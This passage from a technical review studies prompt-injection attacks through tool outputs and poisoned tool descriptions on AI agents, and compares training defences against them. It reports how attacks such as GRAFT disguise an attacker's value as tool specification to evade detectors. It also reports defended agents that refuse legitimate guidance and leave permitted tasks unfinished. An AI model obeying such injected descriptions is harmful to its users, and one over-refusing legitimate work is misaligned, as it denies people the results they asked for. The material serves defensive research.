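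Displacement would make the benefit smaller and might cause further harm, because two plausible calls resemble each other more than a call resembles an empty output. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely, so training one to prefer `read_file` to `open_document` could make a third tool more likely. If clean accuracy fell, researchers could repeat the run without the pairs that have the highest CHES scores.

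A third experiment would vary the share of clean pairs, for example from 10% to 90%, while keeping the poisoned pairs the same. If the imbalance matters, clean accuracy should rise with that share. Adding pairs also adds training updates, so each run would need a control that trains for equally long on the original mix. Running the series with both kinds of rejected answer would also be worthwhile. If extra clean pairs help only when they include plausible wrong tools, the problem is the content of the pairs rather than their number.

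All of these comparisons need a larger test than Dai and colleagues seem to have used. Suppose one version of the training gives 78% clean accuracy and another 83%. With the approximate interval used earlier, each model would have to answer about 480 independent requests before the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Comparing the two models' answers to the same requests could reduce that number, but several training runs would still be needed to rule out luck in the training.

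## Training methods that kept clean accuracy

Some of these comparisons already exist for training against injected tool outputs. In October 2026, Dhouib and colleagues varied the training objective and the training data separately, and both affected how well an agent handled ordinary tasks. Their own method, RAISED, lowered one model's benign utility on AgentDojo by one point, while SecAlign++ lowered it by seven. In another project, reinforcement learning made a small model harder to mislead through tool metadata, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. Neither project covered attacks like GRAFT, but the results of both suggest that the loss in ordinary performance depends heavily on how the model is trained.

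### How far training moves a model

Training against attacks can change a model's output even when there is no attack. To measure this output drift, Dhouib and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, on the same 5,000 records of tool use with injections. They used supervised fine-tuning for one version, DPO for another and self-distillation for the third. They then tested each version on 500 ordinary, tool-free questions that the undefended model had answered correctly.

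Each version read the undefended model's answer, and at every position the researchers compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \parallel p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Here $q(v)$ is the undefended model's probability for token $v$, and $p(v)$ is the trained model's. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. Swapping $q$ and $p$ gives a different number, so the table includes both. The last column gives both values after training on twice as many records.

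| Training | KL, undefended to trained | KL, trained to undefended | Both, after longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.061 and 0.077 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.037 and 0.040 |
| Self-distillation | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 and 0.002 |

Self-distillation caused about 30 times less drift than DPO and 44 to 55 times less than supervised training. A drift of 0.029 per token would make a typical 50-token answer from the undefended model roughly a quarter as likely as before, while a drift of 0.001 would make it about 5% less likely.

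Since the questions had no tools, these figures don't measure how much the probabilities of tool calls changed. A model could also drift far by rewording its answers and still call every tool correctly. Dhouib and colleagues therefore present drift as a possible contributor to the loss of utility, not a proven cause.

They also tested how the trained agents responded when a tool's output contained legitimate directions. In one task, a user asks for a password change and a tool emails a verification code. The undefended model finds the code and finishes the job, but a defended model stops and asks the user for it, despite instructions to complete the task alone. Across eleven such tasks on two models, SecAlign++ left six unfinished and supervised training left all eleven unfinished. The undefended and RAISED models finished every one. The researchers picked these tasks as illustrations and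 designed seven of them, so the counts don't measure how common the problem is.

### How RAISED works

RAISED relies on the undefended model already behaving acceptably when there is no injection, so training only has to make it behave the same way when one appears.

A frozen copy of the model first produces the training data, in three steps:

1. It writes a small simulated environment with three to six tools, some data for them to act on, a user request and a program that checks whether the agent has fulfilled the request. Most requests need three to eight calls, with later calls depending on earlier results.
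2. In a fresh session, the same model tries to complete the request. The researchers keep the record only if the attempt succeeds. If the task changes data, the check must also fail before the agent starts, which excludes requests that need no work.
3. The model then takes the attacker's part and writes injections for some of the tool outputs in the record. It sees the output and the available tools, but not the user's request.

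The prompts for the first step favour tasks in which a tool's output should determine what the agent does next. For example, an error message might name the corrected record to use, or an action that looks finished might turn out to be pending. In some of these tasks, the legitimate guidance is deliberately worded like an injection, so the model cannot learn to tell good directions from bad ones by their wording alone. Dhouib and colleagues collected 10,000 records for each model this way.

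A second copy of the model, the student, then trains on the records. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_i \parallel p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)$$

- $\tau$ is a record, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over records.
- $i$ runs over the tokens that the model wrote in the record.
- $q_i$ is the frozen copy's set of probabilities for the next token, given the clean text so far.
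- $h'_i$ is the text that the student reads, which contains the injections in half of the cases.
- $p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)$ is the student's set of probabilities for the next token.

The student therefore learns to reproduce, when there is an injection, the probabilities the undefended model gave without it. The same loss keeps the student close to its starting point on inputs with no injection. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary would take too much space, so the researchers kept the 256 most likely tokens at each position and combined the rest into a single figure.

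The KL loss penalises errors that the DPO loss can miss. In the earlier invented example, the DPO loss fell even though `open_document`, the wrong call, had become more likely than `read_file`. If we treat the choice of call as one step, the same change would raise the KL loss from 0 to 0.46.

### Results on whole tasks

Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED and their own shortened version of SecAlign++ on three models, using AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Outside content in AgentDyn can include both malicious instructions and ones the agent needs to follow, so an agent that ignores them all will fail. Figures for the trained models are percentages averaged over three training runs.

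| Model | Training | AgentDojo, benign utility | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDyn, benign utility | AgentDyn, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | None | 84.5 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | RAISED | 83.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | None | 48.5 | 11.7 | 25.0 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | SecAlign++ | 50.2 | 4.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 |
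| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | RAISED | 50.2 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 88.7 | 5.8 | 66.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SecAlign++ | 88.7 | 1.9 | 70.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | RAISED | 87.3 | 0.9 | 68.3 | 0.1 |

SecAlign++ and RAISED differed most clearly in benign utility on Gemma. They stopped attacks about equally well, but SecAlign++ lost 16 points on AgentDyn and RAISED lost less than 2. The three SecAlign++ runs gave very similar AgentDyn scores, so an unlucky training run doesn't explain the drop. On Nemotron and Qwen, neither method lost more than 3 points on either benchmark.

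RAISED's one-point loss on AgentDojo is one task out of 97. If the tests were independent, an approximate 95% interval would run from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 11, so this result alone cannot show that RAISED causes no loss. A large loss is unlikely, though, because the results are consistent across models and benchmarks.

Qwen3.8-27B is also the model that lost 15.3 points of clean tool-selection accuracy in Dai and colleagues' experiment. Two different forms of resistance training barely reduced its performance on whole tasks, so the model isn't unusually fragile, but neither form taught it to discount tool descriptions.

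### Results on tool calls

Five other benchmarks measure tool use without attacks in more detail, and two are especially relevant here. ToolTalk counts a conversation as a success only if the agent makes every required call and no wrong call that changes something. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) requires the right functions with valid arguments on every turn. The table gives the change from the undefended model in percentage points.

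| Model | Training | ToolTalk | BFCL | WorkBench | Multi-Mission Tool Bench | AsyncTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | SecAlign++ | +1.7 | −1.0 | +10.1 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| Gemma | RAISED | +3.4 | +0.2 | +5.6 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Nemotron | SecAlign++ | −3.0 | +3.0 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −2.5 |
| Nemotron | RAISED | −3.5 | +2.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen | SecAlign++ | −1.3 | −0.7 | +1.0 | −2.6 | +0.6 |
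| Qwen | RAISED | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

SecAlign++ did about as well as RAISED on these five benchmarks, even on Gemma, probably because they seldom depend on following directions in a tool's output, which is where SecAlign++ seems to hurt performance. It is encouraging that both methods preserved the basic skill of picking a tool and filling in its arguments. However, anyone who relied on these benchmarks alone would have missed the 16-point drop on AgentDyn.

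SecAlign++ also did more damage with longer training. Dhouib and colleagues used 313 training steps in the main comparison, then doubled the number. On Nemotron, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, while AgentDyn utility stayed at 22.2% and scores on four of the five tool benchmarks fell by 0.5 to 2.2 points. The largest losses were on tests unrelated to tools, such as MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, where the score fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Scores on HumanEval, another programming test, did not decline, so the model had probably developed a formatting fault rather than lost its ability to program. A developer selecting for the lowest attack success would have chosen this version despite these losses.

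RAISED trained for about as many steps as the longer SecAlign++ run without similar damage.

### The objective and the data

RAISED uses a different loss and different training data from SecAlign++, so Dhouib and colleagues also tested the effect of each separately on Gemma. As an alternative to the model's own tasks, they used Glaive, a public collection of synthetic function-calling conversations, and inserted unrelated instructions into its tool outputs. The table gives benign utility as a percentage. Attack success was 2.3% or lower in every trained version.

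| Data | Objective | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | None | 84.5 | 61.7 |
| Glaive | Supervised | 73.2 | 17.5 |
| Glaive | DPO | 79.1 | 48.6 |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1 | 55.5 |
| Self-generated | DPO | 82.2 | 55.6 |
| Self-generated | Self-distillation (RAISED) | 83.5 | 60.0 |

Compared with DPO on Glaive, changing only the objective raised the AgentDyn score by 6.9 points, and changing only the data raised it by 7.0. On AgentDojo, changing the data helped more. With suitable data, DPO lost only 2.3 points on AgentDojo and 6.1 on AgentDyn, so any likelihood displacement did limited harm in that case. Supervised training on Glaive did far more harm, reducing the model's AgentDyn score by more than two thirds.

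The self-generated data helped mainly because of the kinds of task in it. When the researchers stopped steering the model towards tasks with legitimate guidance in tool outputs, utility fell to 80.8% on AgentDojo and 56.7% on AgentDyn, close to the results with Glaive. This is the best evidence so far that part of the loss comes from training models to ignore bad directions without enough practice at following good ones.

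For tool descriptions, the equivalent would be training on choices between similar tools. RAISED would provide little of this, because its prompts specify sets of complementary tools rather than near-duplicates. Its loss would still penalize changes to the model's choices, but only for the kinds of choice in its data.

### What RAISED leaves untested

All the attacks in these tests arrive in tool outputs. To adapt the method to tool descriptions, a developer could give the student a poisoned description and train it to match the probabilities that the frozen copy produces with the honest one. The developer writes both versions, so they know the right target during training. Nobody has published such an experiment.

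The attacks were also fixed in advance. Dhouib and colleagues did try PISmith, which trains an attacker model against a particular target, but for most combinations of model and defence the attacker never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

Self-distillation also preserves the undefended model's mistakes. If the model picks the wrong tool for 7% of clean requests, the training teaches it to keep doing so. The largest model tested has 30 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind most commercial agents.

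### Reinforcement learning on misleading metadata

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) alters the tool definitions themselves. It starts from 199 tool-calling requests and applies 22 kinds of disturbance. Some add typing errors or paraphrase the text, while others add duplicate tools, give misleading information about the tools, or return an error after the agent's first call.

The ToolRL-DR training recipe uses domain randomisation, a robotics technique that trains a robot under many varied conditions so that real ones are less unfamiliar. The researchers applied 16 of the 22 disturbances to about 3,900 training examples, leaving out the errors that occur after the first call. Six of the 16 involve misleading information about tools. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small and now old model, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

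For each request, the model writes four answers. A program scores each one, with up to one point for correct format and up to three for the right tool and arguments. Training then makes answers that score above the average of the four more likely and the others less likely. The wrong answers come from the model itself and can include calls to a plausible but wrong tool. Dai and colleagues' clean pairs had no such calls.

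Zhou and colleagues compared ToolRL-DR with a model trained by the same method on undisturbed examples. On clean requests, ToolRL-DR scored 64.3% and the comparison model 63.8%, a difference of one request out of 199. The model scored 60.8% before either kind of training. The table shows percentage accuracy when the tool information was misleading.

| Misleading information | Trained on clean examples | ToolRL-DR |
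|---|---|---|
| Cost, with a suggestive tool name | 19.6 | 46.1 |
| Cost, with a neutral tool name | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| Response time, with a suggestive tool name | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| Response time, with a neutral tool name | 31.4 | 46.1 |
| Cost, with an abbreviated name for the right tool | 6.9 | 11.8 |
| Response time, with an abbreviated name for the right tool | 6.2 | 13.9 |

The paper's analysis of the errors suggests that the tool's name misled the model in the first row, although the paper labels the large gain there as resistance to misleading descriptions. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest reader, and the agent can choose between `read_file` and `read_file_Budget`. The model picks `read_file_Budget` because of its name, even though its description lists a higher price. It should trust the description over the name. With a neutral name, the gain on the cost requests shrank from 26.5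 points to 5.9, about six requests, which could easily be chance. The gain on the response-time requests held up better, at 14.7 points.

ToolRL-DR may therefore teach a model to read descriptions more carefully. This helps with ordinary tool selection but does not protect against deliberately false descriptions, and it could even make them more effective.

Some of the very low scores with abbreviated tool names may reflect the benchmark's marking more than the model. In one example, a user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the model calls `country_info.capital`. The benchmark marks this as wrong because its correct answer is an added tool, `cou_info.cap`, although nothing in the request favours that tool.

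Zhou and colleagues also trained two models on equally large sets, one with the misleading-metadata examples and one without. Adding those examples raised accuracy on misleading metadata from 23.0% to 30.3%. Clean accuracy, calculated from the published gaps between clean and misled accuracy, was 61.8% without the examples and 64.8% with them. The comparison therefore shows no sign that training on them made ordinary tool selection worse.

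The test is too small to rule out a moderate loss of clean accuracy. Each clean score in the main comparison has a 95% interval of plus or minus 6.5 points, and an approximate interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 10. The test would probably have detected a 15-point drop but could have missed a 5-point drop. The disturbances followed fixed rules, and no attacker searched for wording that worked on the trained model. In Dai and colleagues' tests, attacks that searched for effective wording were among the hardest to stop.

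### Teaching a model to reason about injections

Another approach trains a model to think about an injection before it acts. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took records of agents successfully using real MCP tools and inserted injections into the tool outputs. At each step, the model being trained proposed three actions, some of which followed the injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote reasoning that identified the user's goal and any injection, and explained why the correct action was better than the model's proposals.

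The model trains on both the reasoning and the correct action. If $H$ is the record so far, $C$ the reasoning and $a$ the action, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(C \mid H) - \log P_\theta(a \mid H, C)$$

The effect on benign utility depended on the model. The table gives results on AgentDojo in per cent.

| Model | Benign utility, before | Benign utility, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
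|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 | 37.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8 | 51.5 | 17.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 50.5 | 10.9 | 0.8 |

Llama completed nine more tasks after training, while Qwen3-8B completed nine fewer and Qwen3-4B seven fewer. Wang and colleagues describe the method as preserving task performance, which fits the Llama result much better than the Qwen results. Either drop alone could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for both.

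A plausible explanation is that training replaces the model's way of working with its teachers'. Llama is a weak agent and has much to learn from good records of tool use. The Qwen3 models already complete more than half of the tasks, so another model's reasoning may fit them worse than their own. This would agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-5's answers made worse training targets than the model's own, but Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

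They also ran SecAlign++ on the same Llama model, where it lowered benign utility from 27.8% to 23.7%, or four tasks fewer. SecAlign++ has caused a modest loss of utility on this small model, as it has on others.

The reasoning did make the defence stronger against an attacker that adapts. Wang and colleagues tested this on the InjecAgent benchmark with RL-Hammer, which trains a separate attacker model for each target. Attack success against Qwen3-8B ended at 17.0%, compared with 65.0% without the part of the reasoning that compared the correct action with the model's own proposals. Turning off reasoning while the trained model was in use also raised attack success on AgentDojo from 1.1% to 14.3%.

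*ReasAlign* (2026) also trains a model to reason about injections, and includes a case in which SecAlign++ ignores too much. The user's message tells the model only to follow the user's instructions about some submitted content, which contains both the real task and an injection. The SecAlign++ model ignores both, while the ReasAlign model tells them apart and completes the task. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, and this one involves a question about a text instead of a choice of tools.

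The instruction hierarchy, a related method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, trains a model to put privileged instructions ahead of less privileged ones. It offers little protection against poisoned descriptions if the host loads them into the system prompt, where they rank as high as the operator's instructions. A developer could rank descriptions below the user's request, which would help when the user names `read_file` and a description contains an instruction to use `open_document`. But most users don't name a tool, so the agent has to rely on the descriptions to choose one.

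## Whether some loss is unavoidable

Dai and colleagues call their result "a clear trade-off" between robustness and ordinary tool use, at least for this kind of fine-tuning. Some theoretical work goes further and argues that no agent can resist every injection without also rejecting some legitimate guidance. A trade-off can be inherent in three senses:

- It can be a limit of information, if no rule that sees only the text in the model's context could avoid the loss.
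- It can be a limit of resources, if a good rule exists but no practical amount of data or size of model would be enough to learn it.
- It can be a limit of current recipes, if better training would avoid the loss but nobody has developed it yet.

The 15.3-point loss is direct evidence only that current recipes are limited. RAISED and ToolRL-DR lost little or no measurable accuracy against other kinds of misleading text, which suggests that recipes can improve. But no recipe can teach a model to use information that isn't in the text.

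### Two tools that differ only in their claims

Suppose an agent has to choose between `reader_a` and `reader_b`. They take the same arguments, their names are uninformative, and the host lists them in random order. According to its description, one tool is the more accurate on scanned contracts, which is what the user needs. The agent reads the same text whether the description is true and that tool is the right choice, or the description is false and the tool belongs to an attacker.

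Let $h$ be the probability that the agent heeds the claim. Otherwise, it picks one of the two tools at random. Its clean accuracy is

$$h + \frac{1-h}{2} = \frac{1+h}{2}$$

The probability of choosing the tool with the false claim is also $(1+h)/2$, because the agent cannot tell which case it is in. Accuracy and this probability are both 100% for an agent that always heeds the claim, 80% with $h$ = 0.6, and 50% with $h$ = 0. Lowering the probability by one percentage point therefore lowers accuracy by one point, however large the model is and however long the developer trains it.

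Partial trust is no better than a compromise between the extremes. If $p$ is again the share of poisoned requests and $c$ the number of ordinary failures that are as bad as one successful attack, the expected cost per request is

$$(1-p)\,\frac{1-h}{2} + p\,c\,\frac{1+h}{2}$$

This is a straight line in $h$, so the loss is lowest at one end. The agent should always heed the claim if $pc$ is less than $1-p$ and never heed it if $pc$ is greater. At $c$ = 10, never heeding it is better only when more than 9.1% of requests involve a tool that makes a false claim. The threshold for Dai and colleagues' training was 3.2%, because their model lost less accuracy for each point of safety gained.

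### What the impossibility results assume

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, proved a general version of this result. Let $o$ be everything an agent can observe when it decides whether to act, including the results of any checks it has made. Let $\pi(o)$ be the probability that it acts. If an honest case and an attack produce the same $o$, then

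$$\underbrace{\pi(o)}_{\text{acts during the attack}} + \underbrace{1-\pi(o)}_{\text{fails to act in the honest case}} = 1$$

The two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. This holds for any way of deciding, even one with no fixed probability of trust.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it applies only where a legitimate case and an attack look identical to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that every deployment has such pairs, but they expect these pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision. They also note that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity.

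Often the user's request already does so. Requests in MCPTox include the argument value to use, so a model that always took the value from the request would resist an attack on that value and lose nothing. Yet GRAFT succeeded there, without alerting any of five detectors, in an average of 64% of cases across Dai and colleagues' six undefended models. In those cases, the models failed to use the value they had been given. On the two benchmarks whose requests leave the value open, the averages were 94% and 82%. A description is a legitimate source of default values when the request leaves them open, so these cases are more like the two readers.

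A model can identify an attack and still carry it out. Ten of the attacks that Shaikh and Montaruli tried on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, and in four of those the model identified the text as a prompt injection before making the tool call the attacker wanted.

Resistance training can also make a model distinguish less between authorised and unauthorised actions, even when the text makes the difference clear. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. The user asked only for a summary in some runs and authorised a reply in others. The undefended Llama 3.3 70B sent an email about 52% of the time when asked only for a summary and 97% of the time with authorisation. The SecAlign++ version sent one about 87% of the time without authorisation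 and almost always with it, so the gap shrank from about 46 points to 13. Some of the unauthorised replies are debatable, because the system prompt also let the assistant act on verifiable company policy. But the user's instruction was always in the context, so missing information does not explain the change.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a broader argument about how language models process text. A model converts trusted and untrusted tokens into vectors in the same space and handles them with the same computations. Pant and colleagues ask how well anyone could tell from such a vector whether its source was trusted. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

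$$P_e^{*} = \frac{1}{2}\big(1 - \text{TV}\big)$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same vectors equally often, and 1 if they have no vectors in common. Any overlap makes the error greater than zero.

This reveals little about the size of the problem, since a TV of 0.99 gives an error of only 0.5%. The overlap is certain for the initial vectors, because the same word starts with the same vector wherever it comes from. But a model's choice depends on later vectors, which also reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap but don't prove it. Their result also doesn't cover systems that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by design or let separate software authorise tool calls.

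Even a model that knew exactly where each word of a tool description came from could not tell a true claim about `reader_a` from a false one, because an honest outside developer and an attacker are equally untrusted.

### How much of the measured loss this could explain

The total variation distance (TV) also limits how well a model can choose between tools. Suppose a model follows a certain kind of claim in a share $a$ of honest cases and a share $b$ of poisoned ones. Then $a - b$ cannot exceed the TV between honest and poisoned inputs, whatever rule the model uses. The TV is zero for the two readers, so $a$ and $b$ must be equal.

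In Dai and colleagues' experiment, training lowered attack success by 46.6 points and clean accuracy by 15.3, a ratio of about three to one. The gap between clean accuracy and GRAFT's success rate grew from 8.9 points to 40.2. If both figures measured the same decision, the total variation distance between honest and poisoned inputs would have to be at least 0.40, so the model must have been able to tell many poisoned inputs from honest ones.

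But the figures measure different things, because an attack succeeds only if the model also passes the attacker's value. A model can therefore defeat an attack without losing tool-selection accuracy, by choosing the same tool as before and passing the user's value. The three-to-one exchange is consistent with the idea that the model could partly distinguish the cases, but does not measure how well.

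A rough calculation suggests that missing information explains only part of the loss. Let $s$ be the share of clean requests in which the right choice depends on a claim that nothing else in the context supports or contradicts. If each of these requests has two candidate tools, a model that ignores such claims loses at most $s/2$. To lose 15.3 points this way, $s$ would have to be about 31%. With many candidates, the loss could approach $s$, but $s$ would still have to exceed 15%. That seems high for benchmarks built largely on real servers, where most tools have informative names and do different jobs. Counting these requests by hand in the clean test would settle the question.

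The unavoidable loss also depends on which claims a model ignores. Praise such as "most accurate" is often useless even when honest. In Sneh and colleagues' tests, all five tools suited the job, so an agent that ignored their praise would have lost nothing. But if an agent ignored a statement that a tool can read scanned pages, it would often choose badly.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) argues that attackers also face a trade-off, because a poisoned description must be explicit enough to sway the agent but subtle enough to pass inspection. Dai and colleagues' results partly support this. Simply softening the wording of one template attack reduced its success rate from 88% to 15.5%. When they removed all of GRAFT's search components and left only simple rewriting, its success rate fell from 100% to 16.7% on MCP-SafetyBench and from 88% to 12% on MCPTox. Effective descriptions that read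 like honest ones are therefore rare, but an attacker with a good search method can find them. A test against crude attacks would make honest and poisoned text look easier to separate than they are.

### The same dispute in image classification

Researchers had a similar argument about image classifiers several years earlier. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Training on such altered images makes a classifier more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

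Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple mathematical example in which this loss is unavoidable. Each item has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95.
- Each of $d$ weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

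A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but a classifier that averages only these features is right more than 99% of the time when there are 10,000 of them and $\eta$ = 0.03. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can't reverse the strong feature but can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak features then look exactly like those of an ordinary item with the opposite label.

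Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the fraction is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean items can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on clean items can reach at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both on clean items and under attack. Unlimited training data would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the items themselves.

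Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are not like this. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard image collections, taking the largest difference in any one pixel value as the distance. Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images, this distance was at least three times the size of a standard attack, and in one collection it was 36 times.

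If images of different classes are always more than twice the attack size apart, an attacked image is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class would then be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is "a consequence of current robustness methods".

Their proof shows that such a classifier exists, but it doesn't show that training can find it. The most robust methods they tested did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap and improved accuracy on new images both with and without attacks. This suggests that the limit lies in the training methods, although resources could still be a limit on harder problems.

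The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. Tool listings can resemble either case. If an attacker controls only a tool's description, the tool's name, its input schema and the user's request resemble the strong feature, because they usually indicate the right tool and the attacker cannot change them. The details in the description, such as file types, examples and advice on when to use the tool, resemble the weak features. Together they are very informative, but the attacker can rewrite them all. If Dai and colleagues' trained model did stop using descriptions, it would resemble a robust classifier that relies only on the strong feature.

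Yang and colleagues' argument fits explicit poisoning better, because a command to steal data is very different from an honest description. But a false claim of accuracy can match an honest one word for word. The distance between them is then zero, so no training method can create the separation that Yang and colleagues found in images.

The analogy with images is limited because a small change to an image doesn't alter what it shows, whereas changing one word can make a description false. There is also no standard way to measure the distance between two descriptions, and attackers aren't limited to small edits. But an agent, unlike an image classifier, can look for more evidence, for example by asking the user or using a description generated from the code, as Ye and colleagues propose.

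### Whether better models are more vulnerable

Another argument for an inherent trade-off is that following instructions carefully helps a model use good tool descriptions but also makes it obey poisoned ones. If so, the problem would get worse as models become larger and better.

*MCPTox* is the usual evidence for this. It uses 353 tools from 45 working MCP servers and 1,312 attack cases, which language models wrote and people checked by hand. Some poisoned tools imitate a useful function, others pose as a background process that sets rules for legitimate tools, and a third group changes an argument in a legitimate call. All three kinds give the model commands, so they are explicit poisoning. An attack succeeds if the agent uses a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted.

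Attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average across 20 model settings. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and no model refused more than 3% of the time. The paper concludes that more capable models are often more susceptible, and supports this with tests of Qwen3 models of several sizes, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Qwen3 model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
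|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0 | 41.8 |
| 14B | 5.1 | 27.1 |
| 32B | 23.7 | 58.5 |
| 235B | 17.2 | 50.6 |

Reasoning raised the rate by 22 to 35 points at every model size. Larger size did not consistently raise it, since the 14B model was less vulnerable than the 8B and the 235B was less vulnerable than the 32B. Among models from different companies, vulnerability did not consistently rise with ability either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 34.3%, about half that of the much smaller Phi-4.

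Some low scores may also be unreliable. On the 548 cases in which the poisoned tool poses as a background process, *MCPTox* reports an attack success rate of only 1.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the test. When Li and colleagues ran what appear to be the same cases for their MCP-ITP paper, the rate was 48.2%. After they optimised the descriptions, it rose to 84.2%, the highest of their 12 settings. Rates for the other models in both papers changed much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rate in *MCPTox* accounts for much of the apparent link between capability and attack success among OpenAI's models, and it may come from a difference in set-up.

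*When the Manual Lies* (2026) calls the same pattern a "Paradox of Capability". Its five most capable models followed the poisoned descriptions in more than 89% of cases, while attacks on Qwen3 32B sometimes failed because it could not carry out the several steps they required. Similarly, the most secure model in MCP Security Bench completed the fewest tasks. This is good evidence that a model can appear safe because it is less capable. But the strongest model in *When the Manual Lies* was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so the paper's results are weak evidence of what better training can achieve now.

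Newer models break the pattern, at least for commands to steal data. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests from July 2026, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9% against its successor, Claude Sonnet 5. The rate was 0.4% against Claude Fable 5, but the provider's content filter blocked some of the attacks before the model gave any output. For Mistral's models, the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for the newer Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute such differences mainly to how much each company invests in alignment, a plausible but untested explanation.

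Shaikh and Montaruli's low attack success rates may not all reflect resistance. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 3.6%, but it was 70.9% in *MCPTox*. Its rate was also exactly the same in nine of the agent frameworks, as was Gemma 3's, which would make sense if neither model could make working tool calls there. Shaikh and Montaruli did not test whether the agents could complete the tasks without an attack, so their results can't rule out this explanation or show whether Anthropic's newer models lost any clean accuracy in becoming so resistant. Those models may also have seen similar attacks in training, since the scenarios use published techniques.

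Greater capability seems to make little difference when descriptions read like ordinary documentation. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without alerting a detector in Dai and colleagues' tests on the MCPTox tasks. GRAFT disguises the attacker's value as part of the tool's specification, while the other three attacks rely more on commands.

| Model | GRAFT | AttackMove | CTH-Luna | PISmith-Nano |
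|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.7 | 18.7 | 40.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.2 | 34.7 | 39.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.3 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.0 | 36.0 | 43.7 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 62.7 | 56.0 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

GPT-5.6-Luna resisted CTH-Luna and PISmith-Nano far better than the other models, but it was the most vulnerable to AttackMove. AttackMove optimises its commands separately for each model, so a model that responds more consistently may give the attacker better feedback. Against GRAFT, GPT-5.6-Luna did no better than Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The GRAFT requests state the correct value, so missing information cannot explain the failure. GPT-5.6-Luna's better general ability evidently did not lead it to put the user's value ahead of a plausible false specification, but training aimed at that conflict still might.

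## Defences that leave the model unchanged

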